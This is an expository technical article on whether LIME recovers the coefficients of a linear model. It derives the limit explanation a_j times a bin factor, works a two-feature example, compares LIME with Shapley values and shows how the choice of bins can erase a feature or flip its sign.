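# Does LIME recover the coefficients of a linear model? Guarantees for tabular data and their limits for images

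## How does LIME explain one prediction from a table of numbers?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, and Ribeiro published an open-source Python package, also called LIME. It is now among the most widely used tools of its kind. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that cited the 2016 paper as of January 2025.

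LIME explains the predictions of a model $f$ that takes a row of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number, such as a house price or, for a classifier, the probability of one chosen class. LIME treats $f$ as a *black box*. It only feeds $f$ inputs and collects the outputs, so it works the same way whether $f$ is a neural network or a forest of decision trees. The *instance*, written $\xi$, is the row whose prediction we want to explain.

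*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) uses a case from medical research to show why explanations of individual predictions are useful. A model trained to predict the risk of death from pneumonia gave asthmatic patients a lower risk than others, probably because asthmatics in the training data had received the quickest treatment. A hospital that acted on those predictions would have made asthmatics wait. Explanations of a few predictions could have exposed the problem in time by listing asthma as a factor that lowers the risk.

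Some models need no such help. A linear model,

$$f(x) = a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d + b,$$

carries its explanation in its coefficients: $a_j$ is the change in the output when $x_j$ rises by one unit and the other features stay put. LIME borrows this readability. A linear model will rarely match a complicated $f$ over its whole range, but it may come close in the neighbourhood of one instance. So LIME generates artificial inputs, queries $f$ on them, fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to the inputs most like $\xi$, and shows the user that model's coefficients. The simple model is the *local surrogate*.

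### A test with a known answer

It is hard to judge LIME's explanation of a deep network's prediction because nobody knows the correct one. For a linear black box, the correct explanation is the list of coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_d$. Garreau and von Luxburg treat explaining a linear model as a minimum standard for any explanation method. If a method cannot do this, there is little reason to trust its explanation of a convolutional network. Failing this test would count heavily against LIME, but passing it would not show how LIME behaves on nonlinear models.

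By default, *Tabular LIME*, the version of LIME for rows of numerical features, replaces each number $x_j$ with a 0 or a 1 before it fits a regression. A function that is linear in $x$ is no longer linear in those zeros and ones, so the surrogate cannot reproduce even a linear black box exactly. Ordinary regression on the $x_j$ would return the exact coefficients of a linear function from as few as $d + 1$ well-chosen points, but how Tabular LIME's coefficients relate to the $a_j$ has to be worked out.

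### From one row to a bar chart

For example, suppose a table has two features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, the black box is $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, and the instance to explain is $\xi = (1, 9)$. The black box predicts $2 \cdot 1 - 9 = -7$ for this instance.

LIME first cuts the range of every feature into $p$ intervals, or *bins*. By default, $p = 4$ and the cuts fall at the quartiles of a training table that the user supplies, so each bin holds a quarter of the rows. This table need not be the one used to train $f$. In the example, the cuts fall at −5, 0 and 5 for both features. The first coordinate of $\xi$ lies in the bin from 0 to 5 and the second in the bin from 5 to 10. LIME also records the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. For the bin from 0 to 5, these are 2.5 and about 1.44.

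The bins are meant to make explanations easier to read. They tell the user that feature 1 *being between 0 and 5* matters, rather than just that feature 1 matters. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two other implementations: localModel, which cuts the bins differently for each instance, and iml, which doesn't use bins.

LIME then generates *perturbed samples*, the artificial inputs on which it will query $f$. For each feature of each sample, it picks one of the four bins at random with equal probability. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the bin's two edges, using the bin's recorded mean and standard deviation. Because of the truncation, the drawn values can have a different mean and standard deviation from the recorded ones. In the bin from 0 to 5, the mean stays at 2.5 by symmetry, but the standard deviation falls to about 1.18. In skewed data, the mean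 shifts too.

LIME draws each feature separately, so the samples do not preserve correlations in the training table. Even if height and weight rise together in the data, LIME will query $f$ on very tall people of very low weight. The random draws also do not depend on $\xi$. They cover the whole range of the table, although the word "perturbed" suggests small changes to the instance. LIME uses the instance only in later steps, and only through its bins. As a result, $(1, 9)$ and $(4, 6)$, which share both bins, get the same explanation up to random noise, although $f$ returns −7 for one and 2 for the other.

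LIME now converts each sample into zeros and ones. The *interpretable feature* $z_j$ equals 1 if the sample's $j$-th value fell into the same bin as $\xi_j$, and 0 otherwise. The instance $\xi$ becomes a row of ones. Suppose LIME draws the bin from −5 to 0 for the first feature and the bin from 5 to 10 for the second, then draws the values $x = (-3.1, 6.8)$ from these bins. Only the second bin matches that of $\xi$, so $z = (0, 1)$. The black box returns $2 \cdot (-3.1) - 6.8 = -13.0$.

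Each sample also gets a weight,

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{1} - z\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\|\mathbf{1} - z\|^2$ is simply the number of features whose bin differs from that of $\xi$, and the *bandwidth* $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls as that number grows. With $\nu^2 = 1.5$, a sample that differs in one bin has weight $e^{-1/3} \approx 0.72$, and one that differs in both has weight $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$. With two features there are only four possible patterns of $z$:

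| Bins shared with $\xi$ | $z$ | An example $x$ | $f(x)$ | Weight | Expected number in 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | (4.2, 5.6) | 2.8 | 1 | about 312 |
| first only | (1, 0) | (0.9, −7.2) | 9.0 | 0.72 | about 938 |
| second only | (0, 1) | (−3.1, 6.8) | −13.0 | 0.72 | about 938 |
| neither | (0, 0) | (−8.0, −1.5) | −14.5 | 0.51 | about 2,812 |

Closeness here depends on shared bins, so it can disagree with ordinary distance. The point $(-0.1, 9)$ lies 1.1 away from $\xi$ but across a bin edge, so its weight is 0.72. The point $(4.9, 5.1)$ has full weight even though it lies 5.5 away, because it shares both bins with $\xi$. The weights also fall slowly as fewer bins are shared, which makes LIME less local with these settings than its name suggests. Samples that share neither bin with $\xi$ are so numerous that they carry about 47 per cent of the total weight in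 the example, against 10 per cent for those that share both.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, was the first theoretical analysis of LIME. It bases the weight on the ordinary distance $\|x - \xi\|$ between the sample and the instance, and it assumes that the training data follow an exact Gaussian. Its formulas therefore differ from those for the default package, and numbers from the two papers are not interchangeable.

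With the outputs, the zeros and ones and the weights in hand, LIME fits the surrogate. It looks for an intercept $w_0$ and coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - w_0 - w_1 z_{i1} - \dots - w_d z_{id} \right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of perturbed samples. The sum is a weighted squared error, and the last term is the *ridge penalty*, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The minimising values are the *interpretable coefficients* $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_d$.

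LIME finally shows the user a bar chart of the largest coefficients. In the example, the chart has one bar labelled "0.00 < x_1 <= 5.00" and one labelled "x_2 > 5.00". The length of a bar is the estimated difference in the output of $f$ between samples inside that bin and samples outside it, with the other interpretable feature held fixed.

### The defaults, and a disagreement about the bandwidth

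A guarantee about LIME is useful only if it applies to LIME as people run it, so the settings are worth checking. The LIME package's documentation and source code agree on all the values below. The right-hand column lists what Garreau and von Luxburg assume in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which follows the code as of April 2022.

| Setting | Package default | In the analysis |
|---|---|---|
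| Perturbed samples $n$ | 5,000 | any sufficiently large $n$ |
| Bins per feature $p$ | 4, cut at the quartiles | any $p \geq 2$ |
| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 in the theorem, 1 in the experiments |
| Bandwidth $\nu$ | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | any positive value |
| Feature selection | automatic, at most 10 features | none |
| Kinds of feature | numerical and categorical | numerical only |

Papers disagree about LIME's default bandwidth. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ and *Explaining the Explainer* gives it as $0.75d$, but the code uses $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns. For two features, these formulas give 1.22, 1.5 and 1.06. Knab and colleagues write the weight without the 2 in the denominator, but the code takes the square root of the exponential, which puts the 2 back.

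The example above uses the paper's formula, $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$, which gives $\nu^2 = 1.5$. With the bandwidth from the code, the weights would be 0.64 and 0.41 instead of 0.72 and 0.51. The slip changes these numbers, but the theorem still applies because it covers every positive bandwidth. Under both formulas, $\nu^2$ grows in proportion to $d$, so a sample that shares no bin with the instance oddly keeps the same weight however many features there are, 0.51 by the paper's formula and 0.41 by the code's.

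The theorem assumes there is no ridge penalty, but in practice a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ has little effect, because it is tiny beside a squared error summed over 5,000 samples. In the example it shrinks each coefficient by roughly 0.15 per cent. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear black box with 5,000 samples and a bandwidth of 10, and found no visible difference between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 1000$ the coefficients shrank noticeably. The penalty also matters at very small bandwidths, where most weights are close to zero and the squared error no longer dominates.

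Feature selection drops features before LIME's final fit to keep the chart short. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the fit most. For more than six, it fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The default is ten, so a table with ten or fewer columns keeps all its features and the analysis applies unchanged. For wider tables, the chart shows only part of the surrogate. The remaining coefficients should barely change, because LIME draws the features independently and none can substitute for another in the fit.

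The code differs from the textbook description in some smaller ways. It picks each bin with probability proportional to the number of training rows in it, so the bins are equally likely when the quartiles split the data evenly. A column with many repeated values can have fewer than four bins. The code also includes the instance itself among the 5,000 samples. It places an instance outside the range of the training table in the outermost bin, whereas the theorem covers only instances inside that range.

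### What it could mean to recover the coefficients

"LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model" can mean several things, some much weaker than others. With the true coefficients $(2, -1)$, the possibilities look like this:

| What LIME gets right | A report that would qualify |
|---|---|
| The coefficients themselves | (2, −1) |
| The coefficients up to one common factor | (6, −3) |
| Each coefficient up to a known factor of its own | (2, −4), with known factors 1 and 4 |
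| The signs | (0.1, −50) |
| The ranking by size | (−9, −3) |
| Which coefficients are non-zero | (−1, 7) |

If LIME multiplies all the coefficients by the same positive factor, the result is nearly as good as the coefficients themselves, because the signs, the ranking and all the ratios stay the same. If it multiplies each coefficient by its own positive factor, the signs stay the same but the ranking may change. For example, a reader who sees the coefficients reported as (2, −4) would conclude that the second feature counts for more than the first, when per unit it counts for half as much.

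The factors in the third row must be known, because recovery up to unknown positive factors guarantees only the signs. Any report with the right signs equals the true coefficients times some positive numbers. If the factors depend only on the bins, the bandwidth and the instance, someone can compute them and divide them out to get the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this kind of recovery. When they write that explanations are proportional to the coefficients of $f$, they mean that each coefficient is multiplied by a factor that varies from feature to feature. The package neither computes nor displays these factors.

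LIME cannot in general recover the coefficients themselves, however many samples it draws, because they depend on the features' units and the interpretable coefficients do not. If $x_1$ is a length and someone converts it from metres to centimetres, $a_1$ must fall to a hundredth of its value for the model to make the same predictions. But the quartiles are rescaled with the data, so every sample keeps its zeros and ones, its weight and its output, and the interpretable coefficient does not change. The order of the $a_j$ by size also depends on the units, which makes it somewhat less serious when LIME fails to preserve that order. In the running example, however, both features have the same range, so a difference in units does not excuse the lost ranking.

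At a minimum, LIME should recover which coefficients are non-zero, and in practice this may be what users care about most. Someone checking whether a lending model uses a forbidden variable wants to know whether that variable's coefficient is zero, and will accept a coefficient on an odd scale.

### What "with high probability" refers to

Run LIME twice on the same instance and the coefficients will differ slightly, because the perturbed samples differ. Knab and colleagues list this variation between repeated runs among the method's recognised problems. It also means that no theorem can promise an exact value for $\hat\beta$. What a theorem can promise is that $\hat\beta$ lands close to a fixed vector $\beta$, the *limit explanation*, in nearly all runs. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any failure rate $\eta$, once $n$ is large enough,

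$$\mathbb{P}\left(\|\hat\beta - \beta\| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq \eta.$$

The probability here is over LIME's own random draws of bins and of values inside them. The black box, the instance, the bins themselves and the training table all stay fixed. With $\eta = 0.05$, if a user explained the same prediction repeatedly with fresh random numbers, at most one run in twenty would miss $\beta$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. This does not mean that the explanation is right for 95 per cent of instances, or that it would stay the same with newly collected training data. New data would move the quartiles, which would change the limit explanation.

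In the running example with 5,000 samples, the calculated standard deviation between runs is about 0.25 for the first interpretable coefficient and about 0.34 for the second. Four times as many samples would halve both figures. The package also lets the user fix the random seed so that every run returns identical coefficients. This makes the result reproducible but no closer to $\beta$, because every run repeats the same random error.

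## What coefficients does LIME report for a linear model?

When the black box is linear, LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ approaches $\beta_j = a_j v_j$ as the number of perturbed samples grows. The scale factor $v_j$ is the mean of $x_j over samples that share the instance's bin, minus its mean over the other samples. It depends on where the bins lie and which one contains $\xi_j$, but not on the bandwidth, the other features or the coefficients of $f$. Garreau and von Luxburg derive this result in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* from a formula that covers any bounded black box.

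### The regression as two averages

Without the ridge penalty, LIME's surrogate is an ordinary weighted least-squares fit. Let $Z$ be the matrix of zeros and ones, with one row per sample and an extra first column of ones for the intercept. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of the weights, and let $y$ hold the outputs $f(x_i)$. Setting the gradient of the squared error to zero gives $(Z^\top W Z)\hat\beta = Z^\top W y$. Dividing both sides by $n$ and solving gives

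$$\hat\beta = \hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Gamma, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \tfrac1n Z^\top W Z, \qquad \hat\Gamma = \tfrac1n Z^\top W y.$$

The intercept now occupies position 0 of $\hat\beta$.

Every entry of these two objects is an average over independent samples. The entries of $\hat\Sigma$ are the averages of $\pi_i$, of $\pi_i z_{ij}$ and of $\pi_i z_{ij} z_{i\ell}$. Those of $\hat\Gamma$ are the averages of $\pi_i f(x_i)$ and of $\pi_i z_{ij} f(x_i)$. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches its expectation, so $\hat\Sigma$ approaches a fixed matrix $\Sigma$ and $\hat\Gamma$ a fixed vector $\Gamma$. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, $\hat\beta$ approaches

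$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\Gamma.$$

This is the limit explanation.

The black-box model affects the coefficients only through $\Gamma$. The matrix $\Sigma$ depends on the number of features, the number of bins and the bandwidth, so the same inverse can be used for every model that LIME explains with those settings.

### Why the matrix has a simple inverse

The inverse of a large matrix of expectations is usually something to compute numerically. Here it has a short formula, because LIME draws each feature separately and because the weight is a product with one factor per feature. With $q = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, a feature contributes a factor of 1 if the sample shares the instance's bin and a factor of $q$ if it does not. The first case has probability $1/p$, so the expected factor is

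$$c = \frac1p + \left(1 - \frac1p\right)q.$$

Independence turns the expectation of the product into a product of expectations, so $\mathbb{E}[\pi] = c^d$. For $\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j]$, only samples with $z_j = 1$ count, and feature $j$ contributes $1/p$ where it previously contributed $c$. The result is $c^{d-1}/p$. The same reasoning gives $\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j z_\ell] = c^{d-2}/p^2$ for two different features. With the abbreviation $\alpha = 1/(pc)$, the whole matrix is

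$$\Sigma = c^d \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \alpha & \cdots & \alpha \\ \alpha & \alpha & & \alpha^2 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \\ \alpha & \alpha^2 & & \alpha \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal repeats the first row because $z_j^2 = z_j$ for a number that is either 0 or 1.

The number $\alpha$ is the share of the total weight that falls on samples in the instance's $j$-th bin. In the running example, with $\nu^2 = 1.5$, $q \approx 0.717$, $c \approx 0.787$ and $\alpha \approx 0.317$, so the quarter of the samples that share the instance's first bin carry about 32 per cent of the weight.

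Suppose we rescale the weights so that they sum to one and read them as probabilities. Then $z_1, \dots, z_d$ behave like independent coin flips that each come up 1 with probability $\alpha$. Each has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and every covariance is $\alpha^2 - \alpha\cdot\alpha = 0$. The block formula for inverting a matrix first takes the intercept's contribution out of the lower-right block, and what it leaves there is exactly this table of variances and covariances. Since the table is diagonal, inverting it means taking the reciprocal of each entry. The full inverse is

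$$\Sigma^{-1} = c^{-d} \begin{pmatrix} 1 + \frac{d\alpha}{1-\alpha} & \frac{-1}{1-\alpha} & \cdots & \frac{-1}{1-\alpha} \\ \frac{-1}{1-\alpha} & \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} & & 0 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \\ \frac{-1}{1-\alpha} & 0 & & \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Row $j$ has only two non-zero entries. The coefficient for feature $j$ therefore needs only two of the $d + 1$ numbers in $\Gamma$.

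### The coefficient for any black box

Multiplying row $j$ by $\Gamma$ and replacing $\alpha$ with $1/(pc)$ gives the main formula of Garreau and von Luxburg:

$$\beta_j = c^{-d}\left\{ \frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)] + \frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(x)] \right\}.$$

The formula requires only that $f$ stays bounded over the range of the training table. A linear function passes, since that range is finite.

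The coin-flip picture makes this easier to read. Let $F$ be the weighted mean of $f$ over all samples, $F_j^{\text{in}}$ its weighted mean over the samples that share the instance's bin on feature $j$, and $F_j^{\text{out}}$ its weighted mean over the rest. The formula then becomes

$$\beta_j = \frac{pc}{pc-1}\left(F_j^{\text{in}} - F\right) = F_j^{\text{in}} - F_j^{\text{out}}.$$

The second step holds because $F$ is a mixture of the two groups, with shares $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. With unlimited samples, each of LIME's feature coefficients is therefore the difference between two weighted averages of the black box's outputs. This would not hold if the features were correlated, because each coefficient would then depend on what the other features explain.

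As the bandwidth grows, all the weights approach 1, and so does $c$. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula then reduces to

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ in the bin of } \xi_j\big] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Big).$$

LIME now compares the average output for samples in the instance's bin with the average output for all samples. The factor in front, 4/3 by default, corrects for the overall average including the bin itself. This comparison is hardly local, since all samples count equally.

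The default settings come close to this limit when there are many features. With ten features, one mismatched bin lowers a sample's weight by only 6 per cent at the bandwidth the paper uses, and by 9 per cent at the bandwidth in the code.

### What a linear model leaves over

Let $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$. Let $m_{j,k}$ be the mean of the values LIME draws for feature $j$ in bin $k$, and let $m_j^*$ be the mean for the bin that contains $\xi_j$.

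To find $\beta_j$, subtract the "out" average of $f$ from the "in" average. The constant $b$ is the same in both and drops out. So does every term $a_\ell x_\ell$ with $\ell \neq j$, because sharing the bin on feature $j$ has no bearing on the other features' values or on their part of the weight. What remains is $a_j$ times a difference between two means of $x_j$. The mean inside the bin is $m_j^*$. Outside it lie $p - 1$ bins, which LIME picks equally often and which all carry the same factor $q$. Their weighted mean is

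$$\frac{q\sum_{k\neq *} m_{j,k}}{(p-1)\,q} = \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{k\neq *} m_{j,k},$$

where $k \neq *$ leaves out the instance's own bin. The factor $q$ was the only place where the bandwidth could enter, and it cancels. The result is Garreau and von Luxburg's corollary for linear models:

$$\beta_j = a_j v_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left(m_j^* - m_{j,k}\right).$$

The sum can run over all $p$ bins because the instance's own bin adds zero.

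Garreau and von Luxburg reach the corollary by way of the weighted mean of all the bins, $\tilde m_j$, in which the instance's bin has weight 1 and the others weight $q$. Since $pc = 1 + (p-1)q$, their algebra runs

$$\frac{pc}{pc-1}\left(m_j^* - \tilde m_j\right) = \frac{1+(p-1)q}{(p-1)q}\cdot\frac{q\sum_{k}(m_j^* - m_{j,k})}{1+(p-1)q} = v_j.$$

Their printed proof drops the factors $1/p$ and $q$ from an intermediate constant, but the corollary itself is correct. If $\bar m_j$ is the plain average of the $p$ bin means, the factor also equals

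$$v_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\left(m_j^* - \bar m_j\right).$$

In this form, $v_j$ measures how far the instance's bin lies from the middle of the feature's range. It is large for bins at the edge and small for bins near the centre, and it can be zero or negative.

Garreau and von Luxburg's corollary implies that the limit explanation for a linear black box is the same at every positive bandwidth. This contradicts their statement that all the interpretable coefficients tend to zero as the bandwidth does. In the package, the coefficients shrink at tiny bandwidths, but only because of the ridge penalty.

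The bandwidth does not cancel out of LIME's coefficients for every model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a test on the German credit data, which has 1,000 rows and 20 features. After a slight change in bandwidth, 20 per cent of LIME's coefficients had the opposite sign, though some of those flips may be sampling noise around coefficients close to zero.

### The running example, solved

The running example has $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $\xi = (1, 9)$, and the four bins of each feature have means −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The value 1 lies in the bin with mean 2.5, and the other three bins average about −0.83. The value 9 lies in the bin with mean 7.5, and the other three average −2.5. So

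$$v_1 = 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33, \qquad v_2 = 7.5 + 2.5 = 10,$$

and the limit explanation is

$$\beta_1 = 2 \cdot 3.33 = 6.67, \qquad \beta_2 = -1 \cdot 10 = -10.$$

LIME ranks $x_2$ first, although the coefficient of $x_1$ is twice as large in magnitude. The order reverses because $x_2 = 9$ lies in an edge bin and $x_1 = 1$ in a central one. More samples would not correct this, because at 5,000 samples the noise between runs is already far smaller than the 3.33 difference in bar length, so nearly every run gives the same wrong order. Dividing each weight by its factor recovers the slopes, $6.67/3.33 = 2$ and $-10/10 = -1$.

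The example also gives a second explanation of why the bandwidth has no effect. There are four possible patterns of shared bins, and for each one we can work out the average output of $f$:

| Bins shared with $\xi$ | Mean of $x_1$ | Mean of $x_2$ | Mean of $f$ | $0.83 + 6.67z_1 - 10z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| first only | 2.5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| second only | −0.83 | 7.5 | −9.17 | −9.17 |
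| neither | −0.83 | −2.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last two columns agree in every row. The average of a linear $f$ within each pattern is exactly linear in the zeros and ones, so a surrogate exists that passes through all four averages. LIME's weights depend only on the pattern, and they determine how much an error at each pattern counts in the fit. Because the best surrogate matches every average exactly, changing the weights does not change it.

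The two averages behind $\beta_1$ change with the bandwidth. At $\nu^2 = 1.5$, the black box averages about 4.32 over samples that share the first bin and −2.34 over the others. With equal weights, the averages are 5 and −1.67, but the difference is 6.67 in both cases.

The intercept, 0.83, is the average output when a sample shares no bin with the instance. Adding it to the two coefficients gives the surrogate's prediction for $\xi$, −2.5, which is the value of $f$ at $(2.5, 7.5)$, the centre of the rectangle formed by the instance's two bins. The black box predicts −7 for $\xi$. A surrogate can therefore miss the prediction it is meant to explain by 4.5 even when its coefficients match the theory exactly. LIME's bar chart shows the coefficients but not this error.

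### A contribution, not a slope

The model coefficient $a_j$ is a slope, measured in units of output per unit of $x_j$. The factor $v_j$ has the units of $x_j$, so $\beta_j = a_j v_j$ has the units of the output. This coefficient estimates the effect on the output of $x_j lying in its current bin rather than another. A feature with a steep slope can have a small $\beta_j$ if its bin is near the middle of the range, as with $x_1$ above.

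This makes $\beta_j$ a relative of the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain among the players of a cooperative game. Applied to a prediction, the method treats the features as the players. It reveals the instance's values one at a time, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages a feature's changes over all the orders in which the values could appear. Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates these values with a weighted regression much like LIME's, but it chooses the weights differently and uses no bins. For a linear $f$ with independent features, the Shapley value is

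$$\phi_j = a_j\left(\xi_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]\right).$$

Compare this with $\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\,a_j(m_j^* - \bar m_j)$. Both multiply the slope by a distance from the average. LIME replaces the instance's value with the mean of its bin and then stretches the result by $p/(p-1)$. For two instances that share both bins, the two methods give:

| Instance | $f(\xi)$ | Shapley values | LIME's limit |
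|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | −7 | 2 and −9 | 6.67 and −10 |
| (4, 6) | 2 | 8 and −6 | 6.67 and −10 |

The Shapley values change with the instance and rank $x_1$ first for the second row. They also add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is 0 here. LIME's coefficients add up to −3.33 in both rows.

Neither method reports the slopes 2 and −1. The Shapley values for $(1, 9)$ also put $x_2$ first, so LIME is not alone in losing the ranking. Unlike the Shapley values, LIME also rounds to bins. Using more, narrower bins reduces this rounding, but it moves LIME towards the Shapley values, not the slopes. With 100 bins per feature, LIME's limit for $(1, 9)$ is about 1.82 and −8.99.

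This affects experiments that score explanation methods against a known answer. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested several methods on models that are sums of separate terms, and took those terms as the true contributions. SHAP came closest to them on all datasets and models, often by several orders of magnitude, while LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the synthetic models. Part of SHAP's lead comes from how the test scores methods. Default LIME returns a stretched and rounded contribution even for a linear model and with unlimited samples, so it would score worse on such a test even when it behaves exactly as the theory predicts.

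*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on models that receive a person's age only after rounding it to a few levels. The correlation between the change in the attribution to age and the change in the predicted probability was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP and about 0.10 for LIME. The paper's first explanation is that Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus its average, so any change in the output must change some feature's attribution, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. The paper adds that noise may hide a real effect in LIME, because its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The LIME in this experiment fits a slope to unbinned values, so its coefficients are a different quantity from $a_jv_j$. But default LIME's intercept is equally free to absorb a change, and in the running example it takes whatever the two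 coefficients leave over.

### The earlier theorem, with true distances

Garreau and von Luxburg had already proved a result of the same form in *Explaining the Explainer*, where the weights use true distances and the training data are Gaussian. Let $\mu_j$ be the Gaussian's mean on feature $j$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, which is the same for all features. The bins are its exact quantile intervals. The limit for a linear black box is

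$$\beta_j = a_j \cdot \frac{-\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

The new factor looks nothing like $v_j$, but it too is a difference between an "in" mean and an "out" mean. Multiplying a Gaussian density by a weight of the form $\exp(-(x_j-\xi_j)^2/(2\nu^2))$ gives, up to a constant, another Gaussian density. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$\tilde\mu_j = \frac{\nu^2\mu_j + \sigma^2\xi_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma = \frac{\nu\sigma}{\sqrt{\nu^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

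(The theorem as printed lacks the square root in $\tilde\sigma$, though the appendix uses the correct value.) The weighting pulls the samples towards the instance and narrows their spread. Under this new Gaussian, $\alpha_j$ is the probability of landing in the instance's bin, which runs from $q_{j-}$ to $q_{j+}$, and

$$\theta_j = \frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(q_{j+}-\tilde\mu_j)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}\right) - \exp\left(-\frac{(q_{j-}-\tilde\mu_j)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

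A standard Gaussian integral gives a mean of $\tilde\mu_j - \theta_j/\alpha_j$ inside the bin and $\tilde\mu_j + \theta_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ outside it. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $-\theta_j/(\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j))$, the factor in the theorem.

The bandwidth does not cancel this time. The weight varies within each bin and from one outside bin to the next, so changing $\nu$ shifts the two means by different amounts. The factor also depends on the exact position of $\xi_j$. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, four bins and $\nu = 1$, an instance value of 1 gives a factor of 1.14. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 share a bin, but their factors are 0.40 and 0.27.

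In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive both results by letting the weight depend on the difference $\tau_j(\xi_j) - \tau_j(x_j)$ for some function $\tau_j$ on each feature. Setting $\tau_j$ to 1 inside the instance's bin and 0 elsewhere gives the default weights, and setting it to the identity gives the weights of the earlier paper. In both cases, the matrix $\Sigma$ keeps its structure, except that each feature has its own $\alpha_j$ instead of a shared $\alpha$, so the same inversion yields both formulas.

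### Do the formulas match what LIME returns?

In the 2020 paper, Garreau and von Luxburg tested the earlier theorem on $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ in a table with ten features, eight of which do not affect $f$. They ran LIME 20 times with $n = 10{,}000$ samples and $\nu = 1$. The coefficients clustered around the predicted values of about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and 0 for the other eight. They did the same with a linear model trained on the Boston housing data, which has 13 features. The coefficients again clustered around the predictions, with only 1,000 samples per run.

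In the first of these experiments, the factors make one bar almost three times as long as the other, even though the two model coefficients have the same size. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not attach much importance to the size of LIME's coefficients.

Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME with its default weights to explain linear functions with arbitrary coefficients in 10 and 20 dimensions. They ran it 100 times on each function, with 5,000 samples, a bandwidth of $\sqrt{0.75d}$ and the package's ridge penalty of 1. The coefficients, averaged over the runs, matched $a_jv_j$. This comparison is by eye, from plots that show the predicted values alongside the spread of the runs.

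The eight zeros in the first experiment do not depend on the choice of weights. If $a_j = 0$, then $a_jv_j = 0$ for any factor $v_j$, and the same holds in the earlier theorem. When the black box is linear and ignores a feature, LIME's coefficient for that feature is sampling noise around zero. But a coefficient near zero does not prove that the black box ignores the feature, because the factor may be near zero instead.

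## Can a relevant feature vanish or change sign?

A relevant feature can vanish or change sign even when the black box is linear and LIME draws unlimited samples. LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ approaches $a_jv_j$, with $v_j = \frac{p}{p-1}(m_j^* - \bar m_j)$, where $m_j^*$ is the mean of the instance's bin and $\bar m_j$ is the average of all the bin means. If the two are equal, the coefficient is zero however large $a_j$ is. If $m_j^*$ is below $\bar m_j$, $v_j$ is negative and the coefficient has the opposite sign from $a_j$.

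### One bin more

If a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and split into five bins instead of the default four, the bin means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. An instance whose value on this feature is 1 falls in the middle bin.

| Bins | Bin that contains 1 | Its mean | Average of the other means | $v_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five bins, the two lower bins balance the two upper ones exactly, so the feature disappears from the explanation. In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ with $\xi = (1, 9)$, the limit explanation changes from (6.67, −10) with four bins to (0, −10) with five. The chart then shows nothing for $x_1$, even though it has the steeper slope. With six bins $x_1$ returns, and with seven it disappears again. Its coefficients for four to eight bins are 6.67, 0, 4, 0 and 2.86.

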